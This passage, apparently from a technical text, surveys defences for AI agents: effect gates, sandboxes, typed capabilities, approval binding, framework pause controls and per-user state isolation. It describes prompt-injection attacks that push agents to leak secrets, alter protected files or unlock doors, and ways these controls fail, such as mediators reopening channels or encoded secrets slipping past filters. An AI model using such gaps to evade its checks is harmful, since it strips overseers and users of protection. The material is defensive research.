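- The network channel sends all outgoing traffic to a proxy on the host. The proxy decrypts each request, checks it and encrypts it again for its destination. This is possible because the virtual machine comes with the proxy's own certificate authority installed.
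- The control channel is a terminal, through which the task arrives and the answer returns.

A tool call and a script the agent has just written reach the gate as the same file operations and network requests. Hempel and colleagues call the resulting protection confinement and base it on three assumptions. The first is that the checked channels are the only ways out of the virtual machine. The second is that the model's provider does not collude with the attacker, since traffic to the provider counts as internal. This assumption is unnecessary if the model runs inside the virtual machine. The third is that the host and the gate are trusted and correct.

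From these assumptions they derive three guarantees, which hold whatever the agent does and however the gate makes its decisions:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the gate.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the gate releases it.
3. Nobody outside ever observes an effect that the gate refused.

Hempel and colleagues define the observable record of a run as the sequence of effects in the order in which the gate released them. Three guarantees follow: every effect in the record has had a decision, each entered the record only on release, and a refused effect never enters it. These guarantees therefore depend almost entirely on the first assumption, which concerns the virtual machine's configuration. If a developer forgets to provide a channel that the agent needs, the task fails and reveals the omission. But adding an unchecked channel, such as a second shared folder,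 removes all three guarantees for anything that passes through it.

Kairos does not hold back the agent's replies, and Hempel and colleagues exclude harm caused by a reply's text alone. If a reply made Ana's chat window fetch an image, the request would bypass the gate because it would come from her computer, not the virtual machine. The guarantees also exclude covert channels, such as signals hidden in the timing of permitted actions.

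#### How Kairos decides

The three guarantees would hold even if the gate released everything, so Kairos also needs a policy for choosing which effects to release. For each effect, the policy first checks whether an explicit rule forbids it, and if so, refuses it. It then checks whether the values that control the effect, such as its destination, match something from a trusted source, for instance the user's request, and finally whether the destination may receive the data. If the effect passes both of these checks, the gate releases it. Otherwise, the gate defers the decision.

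Kairos can defer a decision, unlike the penetration-testing monitor in the previous section, which could only allow or block. Suppose a coding agent is following an online guide, and one step is to add a script that runs whenever the agent saves a change to the project. The script might be malicious, but many legitimate guides include the same step, so refusing it would break ordinary work. Kairos keeps the new file in the separate layer and lets the agent continue. When the agent saves a change, the script runs and tries to send the user's private key to an outside server. The policy blocks that request. A second component, the oracle, then reviews the events so far and discards the script before it reaches the user's real folder.

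Network requests are harder to defer. If the agent needs only confirmation that a request succeeded, Kairos can hold the request and return a placeholder response. A request that fetches a page has to wait for a decision, because the agent cannot continue without the page.

The oracle can be a person, but in the tests it was a language model. It reads untrusted text, so an attacker may be able to persuade it. Hempel and colleagues limit the damage by letting the oracle decide only deferred effects and preventing it from reversing the policy's refusals. They do not claim that the gate always releases the right effects. They also assume, when matching values, that an agent under an attacker's influence does not disguise the data it sends. If it does, confinement is the only remaining defence.

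#### What the tests measured

The main comparison used AgentDojo with GPT-4.1 as the agent. It included Progent, the tool-permission system from the first section, and CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a fixed program before the agent reads any untrusted data. In the strict version of Kairos, the gate refuses whatever it would otherwise defer.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
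|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| Kairos, strict | no measurable difference from Kairos | 42.7% | 34.7% |
| Kairos | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

Comparing the two versions of Kairos shows that the policy stops the attacks, while deferral and the oracle recover work that a strict policy would block. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attack success fell from 37.8% to 1.7%, but task completion under attack also fell, from 55.5% to 37.1%, because later steps often depended on effects that the gate was holding. An attacker that rewrote its text over six rounds succeeded in 8.8% of cases, against 52.4% without a defence. The attacks that still succeeded were aimed at tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle treated the document's instructions as the user's own.

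None of these figures measures confinement. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so there was no virtual machine to escape from. Hempel and colleagues used an adapter to turn each simulated tool call into an event for the gate. The adapter also supplied the name of each tool and the role of its arguments, which a gate at a real boundary would not receive. Each configuration ran once. The timings, however, were measured on the real channels. They were about 1.9 milliseconds for each file operation and 1.2 for each network request, negligible beside the time a model takes to respond.

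### The programming language

Some agents write short programs instead of making separate tool calls, and a compiler can then act as the gate by checking each program before any of it runs. *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent, built in Scala. When the surrounding program reaches a request like `agent[String]("summarise this week's invoices")`, the model writes code to fill that spot. The compiler checks the code as if a developer had typed it there, so the code can use only the variables and functions available at that point and must produce the expected type of result, here text. If the check fails, none of that code runs, and the model receives the compiler's error messages and tries again.

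A capability here is an ordinary value in the program, such as a file handle, and code can cause an effect only while it holds the right value. Scala's optional capture checking tracks which capabilities each value retains, hence the name "tracked capabilities". Suppose a block of code grants access to files and expects text in return. The compiler accepts code that reads a file and returns its contents, but rejects code that returns a function for reading files later, because the function would carry the access out of the block.

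Zhao and colleagues also describe TACIT, a system by Martin Odersky and others that uses tracked capabilities to protect confidential data. TACIT wraps a document in a special type, and a program can process the contents only with a function that holds no capabilities. Such a function cannot open a connection, print anything or call the hosted model, and its result stays wrapped. LACUNA lets the function call a model on the user's machine. This local model can write code to suit the document, while the hosted model plans the work without receiving the text. This closes the route to the hosted model's provider, which Kairos leaves open by assumption.

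The compiler checks the whole program, including branches that may never run. Like other conservative checks made before a program runs, it rejects some harmless code. It usually has no access to run-time values. For example, ordinary Scala types do not track sums of money, so the payment function itself would have to enforce Ana's ceiling.

If a developer forgets to make a function available, agent code that calls it won't compile. The danger is an operation that needs no capability. Zhao and colleagues identify two such operations. Reflection lets a program find and call functions by name while it runs, beyond the compiler's checks, and a program can also start an external process, which runs outside the language. They recommend running agents in the compiler's safe mode, which forbids both. The trusted computing base includes the compiler, the runtime and the surrounding program, which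 makes it large by Anderson's standard.

Agents also solve fewer tasks when they have to write typed code. On τ²-bench, which has 392 customer-service tasks, LACUNA solved 76.0% with the model DeepSeek-v4-flash, while an ordinary tool-calling agent with the same model solved 90.0%. That gap of 14 percentage points is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues describe the results as on par. With a weaker model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, LACUNA solved 29.1% and the ordinary agent 33.2%. Models may improve with practice at this style of programming, as the researchers expect.

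### Combining two checks

Since a wrapper can interpret a request and a sandbox is hard to get round, an obvious plan is to use both. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested that plan on a coding agent that edits a small project and sometimes uploads a status report to an approved server. In the attacks, text in the project's files told the agent to disclose a secret or alter a protected file. They compared five configurations:

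- No check.
- A guard, which examined each proposed tool call and, for web requests, checked only the destination.
- A sandbox with no network access, in which protected files were read-only.
- Both, with a mediator on the host computer that sent the web requests the guard had approved.
- The same combination with a filter that blocked any request containing a complete line from a secret file.

Singh and Srinivasa counted a run as harmful if the secret reached a server, the agent contacted an unauthorised server, or a protected file changed. They determined this by examining the requests servers received and comparing the files, because a log of blocked calls would omit whatever the checks let through. They ran every task twice in each configuration, first with 11 tasks (110 runs) and then with 30 (300 runs).

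| Configuration | Harmful attack runs, first set | Ordinary tasks completed, first set | Harmful attack runs, larger set | Ordinary tasks completed, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 7 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 12 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Guard | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
| Sandbox | 0 of 14 | 6 of 8 | 0 of 36 | 12 of 24 |
| Both, with mediator | 2 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 36 | 24 of 24 |
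| Both, with mediator and line filter | 0 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 2 of 36 | 24 of 24 |

The combination allowed more harm than the sandbox alone. The sandbox blocked every upload. The mediator was meant to let legitimate ones through by sending them from outside the sandbox, where only the guard's rule applied. That rule checked only the destination, so the secret went to the approved server along with the report. The guard could have checked the contents, since they were part of the proposed call, but nobody had written a rule for them.

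The line filter looked sufficient in the first set. In the larger set, it failed on one task in both runs because the agent sent the secret value without the rest of its line. It also failed in a separate test with encoded secrets, and the researchers' own detector missed three encoded disclosures that they found later by decoding the requests. A filter that looks for known secrets must cover every form a secret can take, so listing what the agent may send is more reliable.

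Singh and Srinivasa also tried that in a smaller experiment, with a mediator that accepted only a fixed public message. The first version blocked both attack runs, but it also blocked both legitimate uploads because the agent had written the line break in a different notation. A second version converted the notations to one form before comparing them, and it allowed both legitimate uploads and still blocked both attacks. This works for one known message, but a free-form report has no fixed text to compare against, so the firm would have to decide which facts may appear in it.

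The two layers complemented each other in one respect. The guard checks the path the agent proposes, which may be an alias for a protected file, while the sandbox applies its restriction to the file the path resolves to. In a test with aliases, the sandbox stopped writes that the guard had allowed.

The main pattern recurred in 80 further runs that replaced the earlier software with SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. Among attack runs with a usable result, 4 of 8 were harmful with the guard alone, none of 12 with the sandbox alone, none of 9 with both, and 2 of 7 once a mediator delivered requests. SafeAgents uses a language model to judge some calls. In 12 runs the judge returned no usable verdict, so Singh and Srinivasa left those runs unscored. All their experiments used one small set of hand-written tasks and one model, with two repeats. The experiments show that a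 mediator can reopen a closed channel, but not how often this happens in practice.

These results favour running the office assistant in a sandbox with no network route of its own, and keeping the credentials for the bank and the mail server in a broker outside it. The broker has to check amounts, recipients and contents, because everything that leaves the sandbox goes through it.

### Why the agent has to be isolated

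A gate can check every request it receives and still miss effects, if the agent can act without making a request. Ciliberto and colleagues state precisely what has to be true to rule this out. They count as the agent every process that runs on its behalf, which corresponds to the agent runtime here. Their assumption A7 is that the agent acts on the system only through calls that the gate selects from its requests. It has three parts:

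1. Nothing else the agent does, whether through files, network connections, shared memory or messages to other processes, changes the outside world, the protected records or the internal state of a running tool.
2. A running tool receives nothing from the agent except the input of the call, which is fixed when the call starts.
3. While a tool runs, what happens next to the world and the records depends only on their current values, the tool's internal state and that fixed input.

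The usual way to meet the assumption is to run the agent in a sandbox with no network route, except perhaps to the model's provider, and no access to the gate's files, memory or credentials. This isolates the agent from everything it might affect. The previous section's isolation premise was about protecting one principal's records from another's session, which a sandbox shared by Ana and Ben would not do by itself.

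The benefit of A7 is a result that Ciliberto and colleagues call Lemma 2. Take a tool and an input i. Let Eα(i, s, s′) mean that a run of the tool that starts with records s can pass through records s′ while an agent α is present. Let E•(i, s, s′) mean that the same can happen while none of the agent's processes is running. Then, under A7, for every agent α:

Eα(i, s, s′) ⇒ E•(i, s, s′)

The same implication holds for s and s′ together with the corresponding states of the outside world. By the first two parts of A7, the agent does not change the world, the records or the tool's internal state during any run. By the third part, their next values depend only on their present values and on i. A run without the agent could therefore take them through exactly the same sequence of values.

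The lemma lets a developer analyse the payment tool once, with no agent running, and apply the conclusions to every agent that uses it, including hostile agents and models not yet trained. The developer still has to consider other software, outside services and the passage of time, because these go on with or without the agent.

#### Three ways to fail without isolation

Ciliberto and colleagues also trace what goes wrong if the agent has a second, unchecked route. Suppose Ana's session has paid out 180 euros, and the agent can also log in to the bank directly. While an approved tool is running, the agent pays 400 euros through that login. Ana has now spent 580 euros, 80 more than her ceiling. The guarantee fails in one of three ways, depending on what happens to the record:

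- The record still reads 180. It complies with the ceiling, but it no longer describes the world. Correcting it afterwards does not help, because the guarantee was supposed to hold at every moment.
- The record changes to 580. It is now accurate, and it shows a breach. The gate approved the running tool on the basis of a model that lists everything that can happen during the call. If the model left out this outcome, the model was wrong. If the model included it, the gate should have refused the call.
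- The firm decides that a record of 180 is an acceptable description of a world in which 580 euros have gone. In that case the ceiling on the record no longer protects Ana's money.

The second case rules out leaving the direct route open and adding its effects to every tool's model. If the agent can break the ceiling during any call, every model will contain a breach. The gate will then have to refuse every call, which may keep the system safe but will prevent it from doing any work.

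#### When direct access is tolerable

Ciliberto and colleagues tolerate direct access when every effect it makes possible is already safe, as with the scratch folder in the previous section. A prepaid card can also meet this condition. Suppose Ana gives the assistant a card that holds 50 euros and works only with listed suppliers. Before the assistant receives it, trusted code adds the full 50 euros to her running total, raising it from 180 to 230 euros. No use of the card can then take her actual spending above that total.

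The argument assumes that the card's issuer declines any charge above the balance. If the issuer allowed such a charge, Ana could lose more than the record shows. She could lose the same amount if the assistant had no card and the gate had approved the purchase.

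## Executing exactly the action that was approved

The proof behind the guarantee gave each decision and its effect the same step number, k, as if nothing could happen between them. In a real system the gap is usually a few milliseconds, but may be an hour if a person has to approve the action. In that time the request can change, a retry can repeat it, or Ana can withdraw her permission. The gate may therefore check every request correctly and still let through an action that nobody authorised.

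### Time of check and time of use

Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use. In 2003 Garfinkel described it as a weakness of tools that intercept system calls. Antivirus products and research systems used these tools, known as system-call wrappers, to add security rules without altering the kernel. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) showed that other code could run between the wrapper's inspection and the kernel's action, even on a machine with one processor. The kernel could therefore carry out a different request from the one the wrapper had inspected. The wrappers' designers had wrongly assumed that a system call was atomic, meaning that nothing could interfere between the inspection and the action.

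In a 2007 post on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog, *USENIX WOOT07, Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, Watson recommended security frameworks that are part of the kernel, such as Linux Security Modules. He thought wrappers were a bad idea unless the operating system was rewritten to pass messages. Message passing helps because the sender cannot alter a message after sending it. An agent's gate can get the same protection by checking, immediately before the action, that the request is still the one it approved.

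### Binding an approval to one request

SecureClaw, the system by Ma and Schmid that returned hints after a refusal, works this way. It divides each action into a preview, which obtains a decision, and a commit, which carries the action out. Three trusted components share the work of the gate. A gateway prepares the request, a policy engine decides on it, and an executor is the only component that can call the bank or the mail server. The protocol has five steps:

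1. The agent runtime proposes a type of action and its inputs. The gateway adds the caller and session, which it has authenticated itself, and context such as the current versions of the policy and of any document involved. The complete request is ρ = (intent, caller, session, inputs, context), where "intent" means only the type of action.
2. The gateway writes the request in a fixed form, Canon(ρ), so that the same request always produces the same bytes. From these it computes a digest, h = HMAC-SHA256(k, Canon(ρ)). A digest is a short fingerprint of the data. This one also depends on a secret key k, so the runtime cannot compute it.
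3. The policy engine decides on the request and issues an approval. This contains h, an action number, a timestamp and the decision, along with an authentication tag made with a second secret key.
4. At commit, the executor writes the request in the fixed form again and recomputes h. It continues only if the tag is genuine, the two digests match, the decision is "allow", the timestamp is recent and nobody has used the action number before. If the action needs a person's confirmation, that confirmation must refer to the same digest.
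5. If every check succeeds, the executor fetches any protected data the request refers to and performs the action. Otherwise it does nothing.

The request to pay Ana's genuine stationery bill specifies Ana, her current session, and a payment of 240 euros to the supplier's listed account. The policy engine finds that the account is on the list and the new total is 420 euros, so it approves the request. If an attacker who controls the runtime then submits the commit with a different account number, the executor's Canon(ρ) contains the new number. Its digest doesn't match the one in the approval, so the executor refuses. The executor doesn't need to consult the supplier list or work out which field changed. The runtime can't repair the mismatch by editing the approval either, because any edit invalidates the tag.

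Ma and Schmid tested a similar payment with four attacks. One raised the amount from 100 to 10,000 dollars, and the others changed the recipient, forged an approval and reused an old approval. The executor refused all four and made the legitimate payment. With the protection switched off, all four attacks succeeded. In a wider suite of 29 cases, the executor refused all 25 attacks and accepted the four legitimate requests. The cases included expired approvals, approvals moved between sessions, and actions without the required confirmation. A policy check averaged about 15 milliseconds on one machine, but that measurement mostly covered decisions, not completed actions.

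### What the proof of binding assumes

The accompanying theorem considers an attacker who controls the whole agent runtime and can ask for previews and attempt commits at will. The attacker wins if the executor ever accepts a request that the policy engine never approved, a request that differs from the approved one, or an approval for the second time. Under the theorem's assumptions:

Pr[attacker wins] ≤ Pr[forging a tag] + Pr[two different requests share a digest]

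The proof sets aside the runs in which either of those rare events happens. In every other run, an accepted approval is genuine and its digest belongs to only one canonical request, so the executor can perform only what the policy engine approved. The second term is about 4 × 10⁻⁵⁴ after a trillion requests, on the usual assumption that HMAC's output looks random.

The engineering assumptions are more likely to fail. One is that requests with the same canonical form always have the same effect. If the form left out the currency, an approval for 240 Swedish kronor would also cover 240 euros. If it named an attached document but not the document's version, somebody could replace the contents after approval.

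Another assumption is that the executor checks an action number and marks it as used in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two copies of a request could arrive together and both find the number unused. The mark also has to survive a crash. The theorem assumes single use, so it is not independent evidence that the executor enforces it. The test suite covers the reuse of an old approval, but not simultaneous commits or crashes.

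Even a perfect check on action numbers would not stop the assistant from paying the same bill twice, because each preview produces a new number. If the assistant pays a 120-euro bill and repeats the step after the software restarts, the policy engine treats the repeat as a new request. Ana's total rises from 180 to 300 and then to 420 euros, within her ceiling both times, and the supplier receives the money twice. Preventing this requires a record of which bills the assistant has paid.

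### Pauses that do not stop everything

Restarts and retries are usually the job of an agent framework, a software library that runs the loop of model calls and tool calls. Frameworks also let a person approve an action before it happens, cancel a run or set a time limit. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, examined whether these controls stop an agent's actions. The standard has four clauses:

- **B1, approval:** no effect that needs approval executes between the pause and the decision.
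- **B2, rejection:** a rejected effect never executes.
- **B3, resumption:** each intended effect executes at most once.
- **B4, cancellation and timeout:** once the caller learns that the run has stopped, no further effect of that run takes place.

An effect executes at its commit point, when the tool can no longer undo it. For an email, that is when the tool hands it over for delivery. No framework formally guarantees these clauses. Khan infers them from documentation, practitioners' guides and the names of the controls. Khan therefore describes a failure as a mismatch with what these sources lead operators to expect, which may or may not be a bug.

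The tests use no language model. Each checks one control in a very small workflow of ordinary functions, where every effect adds a line to a log. Khan defined in advance what would count as a violation, so each test has a yes-or-no result. Leaving out the model removes the main source of randomness and ensures that any failure comes from the framework. The six frameworks were LangGraph and its JavaScript version, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI.

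Five of the six frameworks can pause for approval before an action, but when a step contained parallel branches, all five paused only the branch with the approval request. An action on another branch went ahead, and a later rejection could not undo it. The sixth, CrewAI, asks for a person's review only after a tool has run, so it had no pause to test. Both versions of LangGraph also repeated work when a run resumed, because they restarted the interrupted step from its beginning. The other three that can pause kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it. Cancelled or timed-out work sometimes finished anyway, depending on the framework, the programming language and how the tool ran.

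One of the office assistant's steps might contain both a payment that needs Ana's approval and an email telling the bookkeeper that the bill is paid. The framework pauses the payment but sends the email. If Ana then rejects the payment, the firm's books will wrongly show the bill as paid.

How often this happens depends on the task. Khan ran four models on three tasks chosen to provoke the problem, and an action went through during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. The rate ranged from zero for DeepSeek to 44% for GPT-4o. Whenever a model put the two calls in the same step, the action went ahead. On customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the two models tested mostly made changes one at a time. But when a task called for two separate changes, such as deploying software and announcing it, GPT-4o proposed both together in all 500 runs. Paying a bill and telling the bookkeeper also calls for two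 separate changes.

Khan argues that when branches run in parallel and an approval pauses only its own branch, a framework has three options. It can make the other branches wait, which gives up the parallelism, let their actions through, or require every action to get a decision from a component that the framework's scheduler does not control. A developer could build that component into the framework, but a separate program can serve several frameworks without depending on each one's next release.

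A more robust engine solves only part of the problem. Temporal, a system for long-running workflows, records completed actions and did not repeat them in the tests. It still let a parallel action go ahead during an approval pause, which does not contradict its documentation.

### SoundGate

Khan's repair is SoundGate, a small separate program that decides whether each effect may proceed. Before a tool acts, a wrapper around it submits three items: the run it belongs to, a key that identifies the intended action, and whether the action needs approval. SoundGate applies these rules in order:

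1. If somebody has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this key in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected this key in this run, refuse.
4. If the action needs approval, hold it.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after SoundGate releases the action. When a person approves a held action, SoundGate releases it unless somebody has cancelled the run in the meantime. Cancelling a run also discards everything held for it. A leftover process from a cancelled run may continue computing, but the first rule stops any action it submits.

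In Ana's case, SoundGate would hold both the payment and the email, and would release neither if she rejected both. But the firm first has to decide which actions depend on Ana's answer and mark each one as needing approval, because SoundGate holds individual actions, not whole runs. If the firm marked only the payment, SoundGate would release the email while the payment waited.

#### Recognising the same action twice

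The duplicate rule works only if a key stays the same when the assistant repeats an action and differs for a new one. The invoice number is a good choice for a payment. A digest of the payment's details also stays the same after a restart, but two genuine bills for the same amount from the same supplier would produce the same digest unless the details included the invoice number. Some frameworks supply an identifier for each call, which helps only if it stays the same after a restart.

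If two different actions share a key, SoundGate refuses the second, and somebody will notice the missing payment. If every attempt gets a new key, SoundGate cannot detect a repeat, and the supplier may again receive the money twice. Only the first mistake fails safely, although Khan describes both that way.

SoundGate also cannot detect what the tool does after a release, because neither the run nor the key contains the payee or the amount. A compromised tool could submit one payment and make another. Khan excludes this case because the study concerns honest operators whose wrappers work correctly. A capability design treats the whole runtime as untrusted, so it cannot rely on such a wrapper. It would need an executor like SecureClaw's to compare the action with the approved request and to apply SoundGate's rules at the same moment. Trusted code should also choose the key and decide whether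 an action needs approval; otherwise, an injected instruction could influence both.

#### Crashes and missing answers

SoundGate can keep a log on disk, where it records each release and cancellation before replying. After a crash, it restores the log before accepting requests, so it still detects duplicates and cancelled runs. It does not save held actions, so the tool has to submit them again, and SoundGate holds them again. If SoundGate is unreachable, the wrapper must not act.

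These rules ensure that an action happens at most once, which is weaker than exactly once. Suppose SoundGate releases Ana's payment and the tool crashes before contacting the bank. When the assistant tries again, SoundGate refuses the payment as a duplicate, and the bill remains unpaid. SoundGate cannot determine whether the money has left, so somebody has to ask the bank. Refusing the retry is a sensible choice for payments, because a supplier will complain about a missing payment sooner than about a double one.

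Some actions also have more than one commit point. A card payment may reserve the money first and collect it later. Each stage then needs its own key and decision. If Ana approves the reservation and rejects the collection, the reservation stays in place until somebody cancels it.

### When a developer forgets the wrapper

The wrapper is about 20 lines of Python, and developers can add it without changing the framework. Finding every tool that needs one takes more work. A forgotten tool fails open, so it runs without a SoundGate check and produces no error. Khan provides a program that searches source code for unwrapped calls, but it misses calls chosen at runtime and calls inside third-party libraries.

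Linux can turn this silent failure into a visible one. Khan built and tested two ways of doing so:

- The tool runs in a network namespace, a private view of the network that contains only SoundGate. Any attempt to connect elsewhere fails because no route exists.
- The kernel filters the tool's network calls and permits only SoundGate's address. Every other connection returns a permission error.

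In both cases a forgotten tool fails closed, and the task breaks the first time somebody uses that tool. The spreadsheet tool that leaked Ana's figures would have failed this way. Khan repeated the repair tests for all five Python frameworks inside a network namespace. SoundGate still gave the right answers, and the kernel refused the unwrapped connections.

These tests used harmless local effects. A real payment tool confined in this way could not reach the bank even after a release, so a broker outside the confinement would have to send the payment. The broker could also compare the payment with the approved request, as SecureClaw's executor does.

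The network restrictions do not cover files, memory shared with other programs or messages between programs on the same machine. Khan added a filter on system calls to block these routes. In a test, the filter blocked all three routes, each of which the test tool had used to get out when there was no filter. Blocking every file write is often too strict, so another Linux feature, Landlock, can limit writes to one working folder. All of these protections assume that the kernel is sound.

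### How far the verification reaches

Khan checked SoundGate's rules in several ways, because errors in concurrent programs often appear only when events happen in an unusual order. The first three checks used a mathematical model of the rules. Khan used Verus, a proof tool for Rust, SoundGate's language, to prove the safety properties for one request at a time. TLC, a program that explores every state a model can reach, found no violation in about 75 million states. A separate machine-checked proof extended the result to any number of runs and keys.

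A correct model does not guarantee correct code, so Khan ran the same 12 million random operations on the model and the program and compared their answers and records after each one. They always matched. Khan also used a tool called Loom to test the program with two threads competing for access, in every order the threads could run. These tests are strong, but Khan acknowledges that they do not prove the code implements the model.

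The work found two faults that earlier tests had missed. The first let the program release the same held action twice if a tool resubmitted it without the approval requirement. The second left an action recorded as both released and rejected after a late rejection. Khan fixed both and added tests for them. None of the checks covers the operating system, the disk or the wrappers, so someone could still forget a wrapper even if the core works correctly.

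SoundGate was fast enough for most uses. In 20 retail tasks from τ-bench, with automatic approval, it released all 20 of the changes the agent submitted. The median delay was 1.1 milliseconds per change, in tasks that lasted about 38 seconds. Some tasks went better with SoundGate and others without it, and 20 tasks are too few to show whether it affects completion. Saving every decision to disk raised the median delay to 7 to 11 milliseconds. In that mode, SoundGate handled about 12,000 requests per second from 128 simultaneous clients on one workstation. Khan designed both the system and the tests, and nobody else has reported a comparable evaluation.

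### Withdrawing permission

An approval's authentication tag remains valid after Ana withdraws her permission, so the gate needs a way to discover withdrawals before it acts.

The simplest is an expiry time. If an approval lasts 30 seconds and Ana withdraws her permission after 10, the assistant can still use the approval for up to 20 more seconds. If the executor's clock is 20 seconds behind, the approval lasts 50 seconds, which is why Ma and Schmid assume that clocks stay closely synchronized. A shorter limit leaves less time for misuse but causes more refusals when the bank or the network is slow. A short limit also cannot cover a wait for a person's decision, so if Ana takes an hour to answer, the gate has to issue a new approval afterwards.

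Version numbers can make a withdrawal take effect sooner. SecureClaw's canonical request includes the versions of the policy and the documents involved. If Ana's permissions change from version 12 to version 13, a request rebuilt with the new number has a different digest, so the old approval no longer matches. The executor must look up the current version in trusted records. If it copies the number from the approved request instead, the digests match and the withdrawal has no effect.

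Version checks can also cause unnecessary refusals. If the firm keeps one version number for the whole supplier list, adding a new supplier invalidates every approval still waiting, including Ana's stationery payment. A separate number for each supplier avoids most of these refusals but gives the executor more to look up.

A payment can also stop being permitted while it waits for approval, even if nobody withdraws the permission. Suppose the gate checks Ana's 240-euro payment when her total is 180, then holds it for her approval. Meanwhile, another payment of 200 euros goes through, raising her total to 380. If Ana now approves the first payment and the gate relies on its earlier check, she will have spent 620 euros, 120 more than her ceiling. SoundGate would not prevent this, because its rules contain no spending limits. To prevent it, the gate must either evaluate the access predicate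 again when it releases the payment, or reserve the 240 euros when it first holds the request and return them if Ana says no.

Cancelling a run withdraws all of its permissions at once. A firm can also set SoundGate to reject a single pending request if nobody answers within a time limit, in which case a separate timer program sends the rejection. In Khan's test the limit was half a second, and the rejection held even when a genuine approval arrived later. If Ana still wants the payment, the assistant has to submit it as a new action. Approvals and rejections carry their own authentication tags, so the agent runtime cannot approve its own requests.

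Even a check at the moment of release leaves a small gap before the action takes place. Zhu and Wang's rule of checking and accepting in one step closes this gap within their own system. A gate can close it for Ana's records by blocking other changes while it checks the total and adds the payment, but it cannot block changes to the bank's records. Once the bank has accepted the transfer, withdrawing permission comes too late, and getting the money back is a new action that needs its own approval.

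## Keeping each principal's state separate

Tying an approval to one exact request does not help if the gate checks the wrong person's records. In the earlier isolation trace, a note from Ben's session overwrote an entry in Ana's supplier list, so the gate approved a payment to an attacker. To prevent this, the firm must know everywhere the assistant stores data about Ana or Ben.

### Where the state is

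Memory is only part of it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, survey agents that keep information between tasks, and they also count permissions, credentials, unfinished tasks and audit records as persistent state. Each item has a scope, meaning the users, tasks, tools and times it may serve. In the 435 works they coded, they found more research on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or removing it. The office assistant has at least five kinds to separate:

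- The model's context, which is the text the model reads at each step. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare it to a process's memory, which an operating system keeps away from other processes. All four of the agents they tested mixed trusted and untrusted data in one context.
- Long-term memory, including summaries and search indexes made from older notes.
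- Caches. If the assistant files its answer to "summarise this week's invoices" under the wording of the request, Ben gets Ana's summary when he asks the same question. The lookup has to include the authenticated user.
- Stored credentials, such as passwords, keys and open connections to outside services.
- The gate's own records: who holds which capabilities, which approvals are waiting, and how much of Ana's 500 euros remains.

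*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger of a shared context. In its simulated smart home, an agent served an owner and guests, and one prompt contained both the owner's request to read messages and a guest's instruction to open the front door. The attack remained practical even though the agent used SecAlign, a training method that makes models more resistant to injection. A gate alone would not have solved this, because it has to attribute each request to one person and the prompt contained instructions from two. If the gate treated the whole session as the owner's, the guest could open the door.

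### Leaks and contamination

Shared state can cause leaks, where Ben learns something about Ana's data, and contamination, where something in Ben's session changes what the assistant does for Ana. Fixing one may not fix the other. For example, making Ana's supplier list read-only in Ben's session prevents the contamination in the earlier trace, but Ben can still read the list.

Noninterference covers both. Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the standard definition in 1982, and it works by comparing two runs of the system. Let α be the sequence of everything that all users enter, and let α′ be the same sequence with Ana's inputs removed. Let view(Ben, α) be everything Ben can observe when the system runs on α. Ana does not interfere with Ben if, for every α:

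view(Ben, α) = view(Ben, α′)

This rules out leaks from Ana to Ben. Swapping the names, and counting the effects carried out under Ana's authority as part of her view, rules out contamination of Ana's work by Ben. Language models usually sample their output at random, so both runs have to use the same random choices. Otherwise they could differ for reasons unrelated to the other user. Testing a few pairs of runs can reveal interference but cannot prove its absence, because the definition covers every α.

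The definition covers leaks that a check of file permissions would miss. Suppose the firm lets Ben pay suppliers too, and replaces Ana's limit with a joint limit of 600 euros. Ana has spent 420. Ben's session proposes a payment of 200 euros, and the gate refuses because the total would be 620. It then proposes 180, which the gate allows. Ben can work out that Ana has spent more than 400 euros and no more than 420, although he never opened her records. Without Ana's payments, the gate would have allowed the 200 euros.

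The joint total also violates the isolation premise as stated earlier, since Ana's payments change a figure that the gate reads for Ben. The guarantee about authorised effects would still hold if trusted code kept that figure accurate for both Ana and Ben, because the induction requires only accurate records. The leak would remain unless each had a separate ceiling of 300 euros, but then Ana could not have spent 420 euros.

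Few offices want strict noninterference. Ana is allowed to email Ben, and her email is supposed to change what he sees, so the firm has to list the exceptions it accepts. Declassification is the deliberate, declared release of selected information.

### Outside services that both employees use

Ji and colleagues propose SEAgent, a defence that labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes and tracks how information flows between them. Based on its policies, SEAgent then blocks an action, asks the user or lets the action proceed. Their formal model is useful for working out what noninterference between users would require.

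The system's state in this model consists of each agent's context, the actions it has requested and its replies. An event, such as a user's query or a tool's result, moves the system to its next state. Each query names its user, but the model has only one context per agent. If Ana and Ben use the same agent, their text ends up in the same context, so proving noninterference would first require dividing that context by user.

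Tool results are harder to handle because they come from outside the model, which doesn't specify what they depend on. If Ana and Ben have separate contexts, and the result of each of Ben's tool calls depends only on his own earlier calls, then noninterference follows by induction. At each step, Ben's context is the same with or without Ana, so his agent requests the same actions and receives the same results, and his next context is also the same.

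That assumption fails when both employees use a service that keeps its own state. If the mail provider limits the firm to 100 messages an hour and Ana's session sends 97, only three of Ben's next five messages will go through, though all five would have without Ana's. This happens even if nothing passes between their contexts, memories or records at the gate. Ji and colleagues assume that tools come from a trusted supplier, but even a trustworthy mail tool would report the refusals. A shared calendar or bank balance creates the same dependence.

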